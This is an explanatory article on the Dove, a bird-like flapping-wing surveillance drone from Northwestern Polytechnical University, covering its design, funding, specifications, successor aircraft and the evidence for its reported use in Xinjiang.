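# The Dove: Northwestern Polytechnical University's bird-like surveillance drone

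## What is the Dove, and who developed it?

The Dove is a small uncrewed aircraft that flies by beating its wings and looks much like a bird from the ground. A team led by Song Bifeng developed it at Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) in Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province in north-western China. It weighs a little over 200 grams, carries a video camera and can follow a programmed route without a pilot.

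*China takes surveillance to new heights with flock of robotic Doves* (the 2018 report), by Stephen Chen, appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, in June 2018. It reported that more than 30 military and government agencies had used such drones and related devices in at least five provinces. The report drew attention abroad because it described extensive use in Xinjiang, a far-western region whose large Muslim population already lived under heavy state surveillance, and because people on the ground would have trouble telling the drones from ordinary birds.

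### Flapping wings

An aeroplane's fixed wing produces the lift that balances its weight, its engine overcomes air resistance, and movable surfaces on its wings and tail keep it steady about its three axes, as *Progress of Chinese “Dove” and Future Studies on Flight Mechanism of Birds* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains. A quadcopter, the most familiar kind of small drone, is held up by spinning rotors that push air downwards, and it travels by tilting so that they also push some air backwards. A flapping-wing drone, or ornithopter, flies like a bird, using its beating wings instead of propellers or rotors for both lift and thrust. Its body rises and falls slightly with each beat.

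The Dove is also a micro air vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft small enough for one person to carry and launch by hand. Its operator throws it into the air, and it glides down to land.

Engineers pursue flapping flight despite its difficulty because birds can fly so far on so little energy. *China Tests Dove Surveillance Drone*, the drone news site UAS Vision's reprint of the full 2018 report, cites the bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird of about 290 grams that flies some 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand in eight days without stopping. The Dove is only a little lighter than a godwit but can fly for at most half an hour. Xuan and colleagues rate the take-off, landing and manoeuvring of existing bird-like drones as far inferior to those of real birds.

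By the time Yang, Wang and Song described the aircraft in *Dove* (2018), other groups had already shown that flapping machines could fly, and the NPU team wanted one that could accomplish a task. Xuan and colleagues therefore present the Dove as a system with three parts: the flying platform, the mission payload (chiefly the camera and its video link) and the support equipment. They also set out four questions for designers of such aircraft: how flying creatures fly, why they fly that way, how to build an efficient machine on those principles, and how to turn the machine into something people can use. In their view, most research institutions concentrate on the first two, which are scientific.

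### Song Bifeng and the team

According to the biographical note in Xuan and colleagues, Song earned a bachelor's degree in 1985, a master's in 1988 and a doctorate in 1998, all at NPU. In 2020, the note says, Song was a full professor in NPU's School of Aeronautics, working on aircraft design, micro air vehicles, and the reliability and repairability of systems.

The 2018 report adds two details that later accounts often repeat. It describes Song as a former senior scientist on the programme for the J-20, China's stealth fighter, and reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had honoured Song for work on the Dove. Chen cites the university's website. The 2020 biographical note mentions neither detail, but the omission is weak evidence against them because the note is only three sentences long and covers Song's degrees, current post and research interests. The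 J-20 role is best attributed to the newspaper. The PLA honour is easier to believe because the team lists a national defence prize among its awards.

Three other researchers wrote the main English-language papers on the aircraft with Song. Yang Wenqing and Wang Liguang co-wrote the 2018 design paper, and Xuan Jianlin was the lead author of the 2020 overview. Yang, an associate professor in the School of Aeronautics by 2018, wrote a 2010 thesis on simulating the airflow around flapping wings. Wang's 2013 thesis was on the design of a complete flapping-wing system. Xuan earned a master's degree from NPU in 2007 and was still working towards a doctorate in 2020.

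According to the 2020 paper, Song designed the overall structure of the aircraft and Xuan designed the experimental system. Song Wenping contributed aerodynamic data, Xue Dong tested the mechanisms that drive the wings, and Liang Shaoran designed the control system. A good part of the Dove came out of graduate research, and the paper cites seven NPU theses on flapping flight from 2008 to 2018, on subjects from wind-tunnel equipment to the bending of wings under load.

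### From eight prototypes to a funded project

The work began well before the aircraft was named. Xuan and colleagues write that between 2001 and 2007 the researchers studied how birds fly and built and flew eight prototypes, numbered NWPU-PY-1 to NWPU-PY-8 (NWPU is another abbreviation for the university). The work later received national funding and prizes.

| Years | Event, as Xuan and colleagues list it | Who stood behind it |
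|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Research on bird flight; eight prototypes | No funder named |
| 2007–2010 | First phase of a "China National Project" | The state; no ministry named |
| 2011 | First prize in the first AVIC Cup, an international drone innovation competition | AVIC, the state-owned aircraft manufacturer |
| 2011–2015 | Second phase of the national project | The state; no ministry named |
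| 2012 | Second prize for national defence technology invention | The defence sector |
| 2016 | First prize, Shaanxi Science and Technology | The province |
| 2016–2020 | Third phase of the national project | The state; no ministry named |

Much of the engineering behind the published aircraft was done in the later phases. The team dates its computer modelling of the Dove's aerodynamics to 2012–2017 and the wind-tunnel system that measured the moving wings to 2013–2017. The second and third funding phases coincide with China's five-year plans, which suggests that the work was a regular part of state research planning.

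The clearest sign of military support is the 2012 prize, which the defence sector gave the invention six years before the newspaper story. The prize doesn't show whether the military bought the aircraft or whether any unit flew it. The 2011 award is harder to classify, because AVIC builds both military and civil aircraft.

Civilian funding is just as well documented. The 2020 paper acknowledges grants from two civilian sources, the National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. *鸟翼空气动力学机理的研究现状和进展综述*, a 2021 review of research on bird-wing aerodynamics by Song, Lang and colleagues, acknowledges the same two grants, two more from the foundation and three from Shaanxi's research programme.

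The largest item, the three-phase national project, could be either military or civilian funding. Xuan and colleagues list its phases among the project's awards but do not say which body paid, so the military share of the budget cannot be calculated from their account. It is safest to describe the Dove as a dual-use project with both military and civilian backing. Yang described the market similarly in 2018, telling the Post that the technology had advantages for drones "in the military and civilian sectors", according to UAS Vision's reprint of the interview.

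The Dove won a defence prize and reportedly received a PLA honour, but some later coverage understates its military ties. EurAsian Times' *A Bird, Plane Or Drone?*, an article on newer flapping-wing aircraft from the same university, describes the project as currently free from military involvement. That may be true of the newer aircraft, but it does not fit the Dove's history.

### The university and the military

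The Dove's home institution, Northwestern Polytechnical University, has military roots. The university says it comes under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, specialises in aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering, and descends from three older institutions. One was the air force engineering department of the Harbin Military Academy of Engineering.

NPU has also made drones for the armed forces, on a far larger scale than anything known about the Dove. EurAsian Times quotes the university tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, as saying that NPU is the only Chinese university to host a defence laboratory for uncrewed aircraft. The institute also credits NPU with the ASN series of drones, made by Aisheng Technology Group, then the university's subsidiary. The Chinese military was Aisheng's largest customer, and the company once claimed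 to produce 90% of China's drones, though the quotation doesn't date that claim.

These ties show that NPU had experience supplying the PLA and a way to do so, but not that it supplied the Dove that way. Xuan and colleagues list their affiliations as NPU's Institute of Flight Vehicle Innovation and its research institutes in Shenzhen and Taicang, and mention neither Aisheng nor the drone laboratory.

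The United States has restricted exports to NPU since 14 May 2001, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) rule added the university and eleven other Chinese organisations, several of them rocket and missile institutes, to the Entity List. Exporters need a government licence to send specified goods to the foreign institutions on this list. The rule required a licence for most items on the US control list, but exempted some low-sensitivity classifications and EAR99, the residual category for goods that the regulations cover but the control list does not name. Officials were to review each application and refuse it if the export would make a material contribution to the proliferation of missiles.

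The restriction widened fifteen years later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) extended the licence requirement for NPU and eleven other Chinese entities to every item subject to the US export regulations. It did so because the United States was moving certain encryption products off its control list and into EAR99, which would otherwise have let exporters send them to these twelve entities without a licence. The rule cited no new conduct by the university and kept the missile standard for reviewing applications.

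Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022) shows that NPU was still on the list on 10 January 2022, when it was last updated. Neither US rule set an end date. A listed institution may ask for removal, and a committee of US government departments decides.

The Entity List is a US export-control measure, and the standard that the 2001 rule applied to NPU concerned missiles. Press accounts are sometimes less precise. EurAsian Times, for instance, attributes NPU's place on a US "sanctions list" to its association with the PLA. The listing dates from the year the bird-flight research began, long before the Dove existed, so it is evidence about the university but not about this aircraft.

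### One Chinese name, several English ones

In Chinese the aircraft is called 信鸽 (*xinge*). The first character means a letter or message, and the second covers both pigeons and doves. Together they form the everyday word for a homing or carrier pigeon. The team chose "Dove" for its English papers, and the paper by Xuan and colleagues has 信鸽 in its Chinese abstract and "Dove" in its English one. When an NPU aircraft with the same Chinese name set an endurance record in 2023, the state newspaper China Daily translated the name more literally as "Homing Pigeon". EurAsian Times left it as "Xinge" and presented it as a drone introduced that October.

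Readers who know only the English names could easily think these are unrelated machines. The shared Chinese name and university suggest a single line of development, although a name alone doesn't show how much of the 2018 design remained in the later aircraft. "Dove" also has an association with peace that the Chinese name, which means "carrier pigeon", lacks. The 2018 report uses that association in its headline, a joke about whether the robotic Doves "come in peace".

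A second confusion, over what "Dove" refers to, matters more for judging the surveillance claims. Yang, Wang and Song use the name for one particular aircraft, with a stated weight and wingspan. Xuan and colleagues also include the payload and support equipment. Chen describes a "spy birds" programme "code-named" Dove, which suggests the name was secret, but the team had published its design paper under that name in an international journal three months before Chen's report. Chen's wording also makes it sound as though the agencies were using the programme's aircraft, but the report's count of more than 30 users covers "birdlike drones and related devices". Some of those agencies may therefore never have flown the aircraft in the team's papers.

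## How does the Dove fly, and what can it do?

The Dove's electric motor spins continuously in one direction. A gear train and a linkage convert this rotation into flapping, at about ten beats a second, and the soft wings turn the flapping into forward thrust.

### From a spinning motor to a wingbeat

A small electric motor turns far faster than a wing of this size can beat, so gears slow the rotation and increase its turning force. *A review on flapping-wing robots* (Rafee Nekoo, Rashad and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional motor with gears and a linkage as the usual arrangement for flapping robots heavier than 100 grams.

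The Dove's linkage is a pair of crank-rockers, according to the 2018 report reprinted by UAS Vision. A crank is a short arm that turns in full circles. A rod joins its free end to a longer arm, the rocker, which pivots on the body. The lengths of the parts keep the rocker from turning a full circle, so it swings back and forth and moves the wing with it. Each turn of the crank produces one complete wingbeat. In a simple crank-rocker, those lengths also fix how far the wing swings, so the aircraft can beat its wings faster or slower but not through a wider angle. Xuan and colleagues also describe mechanisms that vary the stroke or add sweeping, twisting and folding. Real birds combine all of these motions.

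The Dove's wings deform slightly as they flap, so the aircraft gets both lift and thrust over a whole beat. On the downstroke, air pressure pushes the softer rear part of the wing upwards, so the front edge tilts down and the force on the wing points up and forwards. On the upstroke, the rear part trails below the front edge, the tilt reverses, and the force again points partly forwards but gives much less lift. Engineers call this twist passive because no motor drives it. Rafee Nekoo and colleagues treat it as settled that rigid flapping wings can't produce the thrust flapping-wing robots need.

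The stiffness of the wing matters as much as its outline. Xuan and colleagues compared flexible wings that differed in both, and chose the fourth design in their series for the Dove. Their wind tunnel could hold a full-size model and run at speeds as low as 3 metres per second (m/s).

### Steering and a steady picture

*Key technologies of bird inspired flapping-wing micro aerial vehicles* (Xue, Zhu and Song, 2024), a review from the same team, lists the Dove's controls as ailerons, which are hinged surfaces. They move together to raise or lower the nose, and in opposite directions to roll the aircraft into a turn.

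Holding a course is harder than in an aeroplane because each wingbeat shakes the body. Xuan and colleagues recorded swings of up to 2g in acceleration (twice the pull of gravity), 20° in attitude and 2 m/s in speed. An autopilot that responded to each swing would correct needlessly, because the motion reverses a twentieth of a second later, so it has to respond to the underlying trend.

Xue and colleagues list two control methods that researchers tested on the Dove in flight. One is PID control, a standard technique that corrects an error based on its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The other is active disturbance rejection, which estimates and cancels the combined effect of gusts and modelling errors.

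The same swings shake the camera. It records 30 frames a second, so at ten wingbeats a second each beat spans only three frames, and the raw picture would jolt constantly. According to the 2018 report, software removes much of this movement. *Dove*, the 2018 design paper, describes the live colour video as stabilised.

### Where the weight goes

Xuan and colleagues give a total of 245 grams and list the main parts.

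| Part | Mass |
|---|---|
| Battery (lithium polymer, 2,000 mAh) | 65 g |
| Flapping mechanism, including a 16 g motor | 38 g |
| Video transmitter | 19 g |
| GPS receiver and antenna | 14 g |
| Camera | 10 g |
| Autopilot hardware | 8 g |
| Radio-control receiver | 3.8 g |
| Airspeed meter | 3.3 g |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | about 84 g |

The camera and transmitter together make up 12% of the aircraft's weight, and the transmitter weighs nearly twice as much as the camera. A better camera or a stronger transmitter would have to take weight from the battery, which would shorten the flight time.

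According to the 2018 newspaper report, the drone has a data link with "satellite communication capability". Xuan and colleagues list a GPS receiver, which picks up signals from navigation satellites but can't send anything, and a 2.4 GHz radio link that carries video up to 4 kilometres to the ground. Either the newspaper's source conflated the two, or another version of the drone carried a satellite terminal. The evidence supports only the short-range radio link for the aircraft in the team's papers.

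### Conflicting specifications

| Source | Mass | Wingspan | Endurance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 report, in UAS Vision's reprint | 200 g | 50 cm | up to 30 min | 5 km, from a military evaluation |
| *Dove* (2018) | 220 g | 50 cm | half an hour | video from over 4 km |
| Xuan and colleagues (2020) | 245 g | 60 cm | 20 min | operational radius of 4 km |
| Xue and colleagues (2024) | 256 g | 60 cm | 185 min | – |

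Some of the disagreement between the sources probably reflects real changes, because the aircraft in the team's papers grew heavier and wider between 2018 and 2020. The newspaper's 200 grams could be rounded. The 185-minute figure is for the record-setting Homing Pigeon of 2023, which shares the Dove's Chinese name, and doesn't apply to the earlier aircraft.

Extra weight may explain some of the drop in flight time from 30 minutes to 20, but the 2018 report contains both figures. It gives a maximum of 30 minutes and also cites an unnamed military research centre that credited the drone with "more than 20 minutes" in the air. Twenty minutes is the safer figure for the Dove as a working system.

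The distances also measure different things. The 4-kilometre figure is the drone's maximum working distance from the ground station, and it matches the range of the video link. The military centre's 5 kilometres may be the length of a route, since Xuan and colleagues also list a 5-kilometre pre-programmed mission. At the 2020 cruising speed of 10 m/s, the Dove can cover 12 kilometres in 20 minutes. In calm air, that is enough to fly 6 kilometres out and back, so the radio link limits its range before the battery does.

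### Wind, rain and obstacles

Xuan and colleagues report more than 3,000 flights in over ten regions of China. They conclude that the Dove can operate between −10 °C and 35 °C, in light rain, thin fog and winds up to force 4, a moderate breeze of 5.5 to 7.9 m/s. A force 4 wind blows at a large fraction of the Dove's own speed.

Suppose the Dove flies 4 kilometres with the wind behind it and then comes back. With distance $d$, airspeed $v$ and wind speed $w$, the trip takes

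$$t = \frac{d}{v+w} + \frac{d}{v-w}$$

At 10 m/s in still air, the drone can fly to a point 4 km away and back in about 13 minutes. With a 5.5 m/s wind behind it on the way out, the outward leg takes just over 4 minutes and the return nearly 15, for a total of 19. In a 7.9 m/s wind, the outward leg takes under 4 minutes but the return takes almost 32, for a total of about 35, well over the drone's 20-minute endurance. The trip takes the full 20 minutes in a wind of roughly 5.8 m/s, near the bottom of force 4. Even at the 2018 report's top speed of 40 km/h (about 11 m/s), the trip in the stronger wind takes 24 minutes, and flying faster drains the battery sooner.

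The Dove can therefore fly in winds up to force 4, but not necessarily to its full radius. A careful operator would fly into the wind first. The total time is the same in either order, but this way the drone can turn round early if the battery runs low and return quickly with the wind behind it.

According to the report, Song acknowledged in 2018 that the drones could not fly long distances or hold a course in strong winds, and that heavy rain or snow could badly hamper them. Electromagnetic interference could disrupt their electronics, and they had no means of avoiding collisions, so they tended to hit things when flying low. The collision problem matters most for a surveillance aircraft, because a small camera has to get close to its subject, and flying low puts trees, wires and buildings in the aircraft's path.

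### From 20 minutes to three hours

The Dove is an ornithopter. Most ornithopters flew for only around half an hour until Beihang University in Beijing set a Guinness record of 1 hour 31 minutes, according to Wen (2022), in *Beihang-developed unmanned ornithopter sets Guinness record for longest flight duration*. Beihang announced the record in October 2022, and on 15 November NPU's Owl beat it by flying over Xi'an for 2 hours 34 minutes 38 seconds. The Owl was much bigger than the Dove. Guinness World Records' *Longest flight duration of an unmanned ornithopter (single charge)* gives its weight as 1,050 grams and its wingspan as 1.8 metres.

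Homing Pigeon later flew for longer than Owl at a quarter of the weight. In September 2023 it stayed up for 3 hours 5 minutes 30 seconds on one charge, according to *China's bird-like drone breaks world record flight time* (2023), a story by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that draws on the university's website. CGTN gives the drone's weight as 260 grams and its wingspan as 70 centimetres, ten more than the 2024 review gives. The review is the better source for the wingspan because Song co-wrote it.

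The China Daily article *Drone with flapping wings sets flight record* (Wang, 2023) presented the flight as a new Guinness record, but in June 2026 Guinness's own page still listed Owl's 2022 flight. It is safer to attribute the three-hour figure to the university than to call it a certified record.

If the reported figures are accurate, endurance rose about ninefold between the 2020 paper and the 2023 flight, while weight rose by only 11 to 15 grams. Neither CGTN nor Wang explains how. Suppose the team replaced the camera and transmitter, which weigh 29 grams in the 2020 mass budget, with the same weight of extra battery, and the new battery also stored twice as much energy per gram. The aircraft would then carry about 2.9 times as much energy, but to fly for 185 minutes it would still have to use less than a third of the power the 2020 version used.

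Better wings, a more efficient drive and gliding could each account for part of that saving. Rafee Nekoo and colleagues note that researchers combine flapping with gliding to save energy and make use of the wind. It is unknown which of these methods NPU used, or whether the aircraft carried a working camera on the record flight. A drone on an actual mission might fall well short of that record.

Longer endurance also doesn't extend the range by the same factor. At the review's cruising speeds of 8 to 12 m/s, the drone could cover roughly 90 to 130 kilometres in three hours, but to send live video over a link like the one from 2020, it would still have to stay within 4 kilometres of its ground station. The extra endurance would let it stay over one place for longer. Homing Pigeon isn't much faster than the Dove, so a strong headwind would still stop it.

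### Wings that fold

Other work at NPU focused on agility. In March 2024 the university presented Little Falcon (Xiaosun in Chinese), which folds its wings as it flaps. Qin (2024), in *Meet Xiaosun*, names Chen Ang of the university's flapping-wing group as its developer. The drone folds one wing at a time to turn and extends both to glide, according to DroneXL's *Revolutionary Bird-like Drone Set to Transform Military and Environmental Monitoring*.

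The Dove's engineering probably comes from an earlier aircraft, RoboFalcon. *A Novel Actuation Strategy for an Agile Bio-inspired FWAV* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2021) had already described RoboFalcon, with Chen Ang as lead author. Its drive closely matches the "cone crank mechanism" reported in SOFX's *China develops advanced ornithopter for potential reconnaissance and civilian use*. Qin and DroneXL do not use the name RoboFalcon, so the link is an inference.

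RoboFalcon weighs 600 grams and spans 1.2 metres. Its motor swings an arm around in a cone. The arm flaps the wing and, a quarter of a beat later, works a slider that folds it, so the wing is spread on the way down and tucked on the way up. Birds do the same in level flight, presumably to reduce drag. The flapping angle is $\Phi = 2\arctan(R/H)$, where $R$ is the radius of the crank and $H$ is its distance from the wing's pivot. To turn the aircraft, a small motor keeps one wing partly folded during the downstroke, and the fully spread wing on the other side makes the aircraft roll. In flight tests it rolled through 90° within two and a half wingbeats.

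RoboFalcon2.0, an 800-gram successor to the Dove, can take off by itself, whereas the Dove has to be thrown by hand. *Flapping-wing robot achieves bird-style self-takeoff by adopting reconfigurable mechanisms* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a forward sweep to the downstroke of its wings. The sweep increases lift and raises the nose at low speed, when too little air flows over the tail for it to be of much use.

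The machine took off from the floor of a hangar on a slack safety line. An onboard controller held its attitude while an operator set the target angle. With its normal balance, it lost control of its pitch above about 3 m/s. With the battery moved forward, it accelerated to 6 m/s and levelled out, though it followed commands less well at first. Power use peaked at 400 watts. The machine nearly hovered in simulation, but the team could not reproduce that in real flight.

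### How much can it do by itself?

The Dove flies a route that its operator sets in advance and can change in flight. According to the 2018 report, Gan Xiaohua, chief engineer at a PLA Air Force research institute, called it the only bionic micro drone able to carry out a mission "all by itself". In practice this means holding a course between programmed points while sending back video. Xuan and colleagues list autonomous take-off among the control system's functions, but the Dove is launched by hand, so the autopilot probably takes over only after the throw.

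In 2023, evasion still required human control. When a bird of prey attacked Homing Pigeon during a test, people on the ground steered it away, a member of the team told Wang.

In the 2018 report, Song hoped that advances such as deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, would let the next generation fly in complex formations and make independent decisions. The drones would then "match or surpass the intelligence of creatures found in nature".

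Learned control has since worked in real flight, but on very different machines. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) describes acrobatics by a robot weighing 0.75 grams. Its designers built a controller that planned good manoeuvres but needed too much computing, then trained a neural network to imitate it quickly enough for flight. The robot's computers, power supply and motion-tracking cameras stayed on the ground. A bird-sized drone has to carry its own equipment outdoors, and the Dove's processor in 2020 was a simple microcontroller.

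At NPU, Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined conventional controllers with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error (*Real Time Control of Tandem-Wing Experimental Platform Using Concerto Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In a bench test on a four-winged rig modelled on a dragonfly and fixed to a force sensor, the combination followed the desired wing motion 18% to 61% more accurately than the conventional controllers alone. The two methods that Xue and colleagues list for the Dove's own flight tests involve no learning. Other groups are still building simulators, in which a learning controller can crash without damaging hardware (*FlapSim*, 2026; *A Simulation Platform for Flapping-Wing Vehicles*, 2026).

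Researchers are now actively studying obstacle avoidance, the gap that Song identified in 2018. Rafee Nekoo and colleagues find a growing number of studies on perception and decision-making, although most work in the field still concerns design and basic flight control. *Accurate Trajectory Tracking with Model Predictive Contouring Control for Bird-Scale Flapping-Wing MAVs* (2026) cites one study in which a compact flapping-wing vehicle flew through narrow gaps using vision-based control. That is a more limited task than avoiding wires and branches on an unfamiliar route.

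There is less evidence for formation flight. *A Review of Testing Analysis Research for Bio-inspired Flapping-wing Aerial Vehicles*, by Wen, He and colleagues, cites a 2021 study of efficient formations based on how wild geese fly in lines. Every real flight described above, including those at NPU, involved a single aircraft.

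## Where has the Dove been used, and how strong is the evidence?

The Dove or a closely related drone has probably flown in Xinjiang, and some Chinese agencies have probably used such aircraft. Members of the team that built the Dove have made both claims on the record. The evidence is much weaker for the best-known claim, that the drones are used to watch ordinary people, because the newspaper that made it cited no source.

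### Who told the newspaper what

The claims in the 2018 report come from several kinds of source.

| Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| China uses robotic birds "to surveil people across the country" | No source given |
| Xinjiang has seen extensive use | No source given |
| More than 30 agencies in at least five provinces have deployed "birdlike drones and related devices" | Unnamed "sources" |
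| Almost 2,000 test flights came before real use | An unnamed researcher on the project |
| The technology is in use, but on a small scale | Yang Wenqing, by name |
| The military tested the Dove and saw "practical value" in it | An unpublished government document |
| The Dove and other devices have been in use in Xinjiang and other provinces | Song Bifeng, in a Chinese journal |

The figure of 30 agencies is hard to interpret. Chen names none of them and identifies only one of the five provinces, Xinjiang. An agency could be a national ministry or a county land office, and one that borrowed a single drone would count the same as one that bought fifty. The count also covers "related devices", so the number of aircraft flying can't be determined from it.

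Yang confirmed that the technology was in use but told the Post that "the scale is still small" compared with other types of drone. This seems to conflict with the newspaper's statement that the drones were used "extensively" in Xinjiang. The two could both be true if Xinjiang had most of a small number of aircraft, but Yang's remark is the better guide to scale because it comes from a named source.

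According to Chen, the unnamed researcher, who asked for anonymity because the programme was sensitive, said the technology was still at an early stage and listed police and military work, disaster relief, environmental protection and urban planning only as possible uses. The researcher thought the Chinese market could be worth 10 billion yuan (about US$1.5 billion at the time), and so had a reason to make the drone sound useful, but did not tell the Post that police were already flying it. Chen gives both a place and a purpose for only one flight, an experiment over a flock of sheep in Inner Mongolia.

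The military evaluation is good evidence only that the drone was tested. According to UAS Vision's reprint, the Post saw a recent government document in which an unspecified military research centre judged that the drone had "practical value". The document also quoted Gan Xiaohua, the air force engineer, praising the efficiency of the drone's drive. An army can find practical value in a system without buying it. Without the document's title or date, readers also cannot tell whether the praise came from a neutral trial or from papers supporting an award or a grant.

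### Song's interview

Song's statement is the most important evidence. The Post could not reach Song and relied on an April 2018 interview in *Aeronautical Manufacturing Technology*, a Chinese academic journal. According to UAS Vision's reprint, Song confirmed in the interview that the Dove and other devices had been deployed in Xinjiang and other provinces. Song said "the products" had brought change to environmental protection, land planning and border patrol.

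The interview appeared two months before the foreign coverage, so Song wasn't responding to an accusation. Song also had no obvious reason to make up the location. But a project leader talking to a trade journal is likely to describe a new product's influence generously, and "stimulated change and development" in a sector could mean anything from a demonstration to daily use.

The original interview does not appear to be freely available online, so its wording is known only from the newspaper's translation. The quoted sentence has two gaps, one of them between land planning and border patrol. The missing words could name another use or show which product did which job, so the sentence doesn't establish that the Dove itself patrolled a border.

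### Flying, working and watching

It helps to separate three claims that the coverage tends to run together.

The Dove probably flew in Xinjiang. Song's statement supports this directly, and the main doubt is that the phrase "and other devices" could refer to a different aircraft. Xuan and colleagues do not confirm or rule out flights there, because they discuss their flights as tests and do not name the regions.

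Agencies probably also used such drones in their work, on a small scale. Yang and Song both support this on the record, and the unnamed sources agree. But none of them gave an agency, date or task that anyone could check, and "deployed" might mean a trial of a few weeks.

It is plausible that the drones were used to watch civilians, but nobody has documented it. Chen makes the claim in the opening of the newspaper article without attributing it to anyone. Song named three uses, two of which are civilian surveying or monitoring jobs. The third, border patrol, comes closest to supporting the claim because it is security work that involves looking for people. The rest of the case is an inference that authorities in Xinjiang presumably used the drones to watch people because they used every other means available.

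### How retellings changed the story

Most readers outside China read the story second-hand, in versions that reported the surveillance but left out qualifications. Cuthbertson (2018) wrote in the Independent article *China launches 'spy bird' drone to boost government surveillance* that "flocks" of robotic birds were taking to the skies and that the programme was already operating in at least five provinces. The article included Yang's remark about the small scale but omitted Xinjiang, the military evaluation and the uses that Song had named. Cuthbertson also wrote that livestock reportedly could not distinguish the drone from a real bird, whereas the original report described one flock of sheep that ignored it.

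Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, turned the report that the drones had been used in Xinjiang into a claim that China deployed them there "to step up surveillance levels". It left out Song's interview and attributed the statement that the programme was small to "sources", although Yang had said this on the record.

Abacus, the Post's sister site, made the claim even stronger. In *Flock of birdlike drones on mission to spy across China*, Ye described a government programme that had deployed drones "to spy over" at least five provinces. Chen had applied the word "extensively" only to Xinjiang, but Ye applied it to spying in all five.

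Other outlets added the claim that the drones were watching Chinese citizens. The defence trade outlet Shephard Media was careful about scale in *Chinese UAS attempt to rule the roost*, but wrote that security services were using the drones "to monitor citizens and suspicious activities". NextShark did include Song's interview, but the interview doesn't support its headline, *China Now Has Stealth Bird Drones to Spy on Its People*.

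Later accounts moved further from the original. SOFX's *Chinese military unveils advanced bird shaped reconnaissance drones* says the government launched a "Pigeon" programme in 2018 for urban operations. The 2018 report doesn't mention urban operations, and the project had been running for over a decade when the foreign press noticed it that year. Some online reference entries now define Dove as a Chinese government espionage programme and cite the Independent's article.

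The spying claim was already in Chen's report, whose first sentence warned readers that a bird overhead could be a drone "monitoring your every move". The articles that repeat the claim all depend on that report, so they add no evidence, however many there are.

### What has come out since 2018

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public procurement notice, contract, official denial or confirmed sighting of a Dove in service. No later first-hand account seems to have confirmed the figure of 30 agencies.

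The team's own papers are ambiguous about the Dove's use. Xuan and colleagues call it a "practical application system" in their abstract, but their conclusion, written two years after the newspaper story, describes some bird-like aircraft as "close to practical application". In 2024, Xue and colleagues refer to such aircraft's "application prospects" and list the Dove under flight tests. Neither paper mentions the 30 customers, though engineers might be expected to do so to impress other engineers. They might equally leave out customers in the security services, so the omission only slightly weakens the claim of wide use.

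Wang considers Homing Pigeon, the 2023 record-setter, suitable for reconnaissance, emergency rescue and field biology, but reports no actual deployment. The Droning Company's *Chinese Scientists Set New Record with Advanced Bird-Like Drone* (2025), a trade blog post that draws on CGTN, describes the project as still in testing and not commissioned by the military, and states that the PLA has not officially adopted the aircraft. This account is second-hand and concerns the newer aircraft, so it can't be treated as a denial of what Chen reported about the older one.

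### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The evidence for other kinds of surveillance in Xinjiang is far stronger. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, examined the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that collects data about people and flags those it rates as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. A person familiar with the app recognised the screenshots, and procurement notices identified the supplier as a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor.

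The app showed that officials recorded a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car, and linked these to the person's national identity number. The platform tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Using an unusual amount of electricity, or a phone registered to somebody else, could prompt an investigation. At some checkpoints, machines recognised people's faces and collected identifying data from their phones as they passed.

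Street cameras also send data to the same system. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes how the system processes number plates captured by cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and matches them with other records. Axios reports that more than a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups were sent to internment camps, many after the system flagged them.

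Human rights bodies have continued to report abuses in the region. *UN Report Raises Alarm Over China's Transnational Human Rights Violations* (2025), an article in the exile news outlet Turkistan Times, summarises a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that describes severe restrictions on expression, religion and movement there. In August 2026, rights groups asked the High Commissioner to report publicly on what had followed from the UN human rights office's 2022 assessment, which had found arbitrary and discriminatory detention in the region. Their statement, *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, 2026), cites evidence that state-imposed forced labour has intensified since 2022.

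The IJOP left evidence in the form of code, contracts and witnesses, even though, as Human Rights Watch notes, China's police ministry does not have to disclose its surveillance activities. If the Dove had been a large part of the same effort, similar evidence would probably have surfaced, though a few dozen small drones could easily have left none.

### What the camera could see

The Dove's camera sends 720p video, which is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. BGR's *China Is Using Robotic Bird Drones With Cameras To Monitor Its Citizens* describes it as facing downwards. For a camera looking straight down from height $h$ with a horizontal field of view $\theta$, the width of ground in the picture is

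$$W = 2h\tan\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

The lens angle is not public. If it is 60°, a moderately wide view, the picture from 100 metres up covers about 115 metres of ground, and each pixel covers 9 centimetres.

| Height | Width of picture | Ground per pixel | A head 15 cm wide | A car 4.5 m long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 115 m | 9 cm | under 2 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 30 m | 35 m | 2.7 cm | 5 to 6 pixels | 166 pixels |

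At 100 metres an operator could count people, see which way they were walking and follow a car, but faces would be blurred. At 30 metres a person would have a visible outline, and clothing might help an operator tell people apart, but a face would be only five or six pixels across, and recognising one usually takes dozens. With this lens, getting 40 would mean flying about 4 metres above the person's head, and a camera pointing straight down would mostly see hair or a hat. Nor could that camera read an upright number plate.

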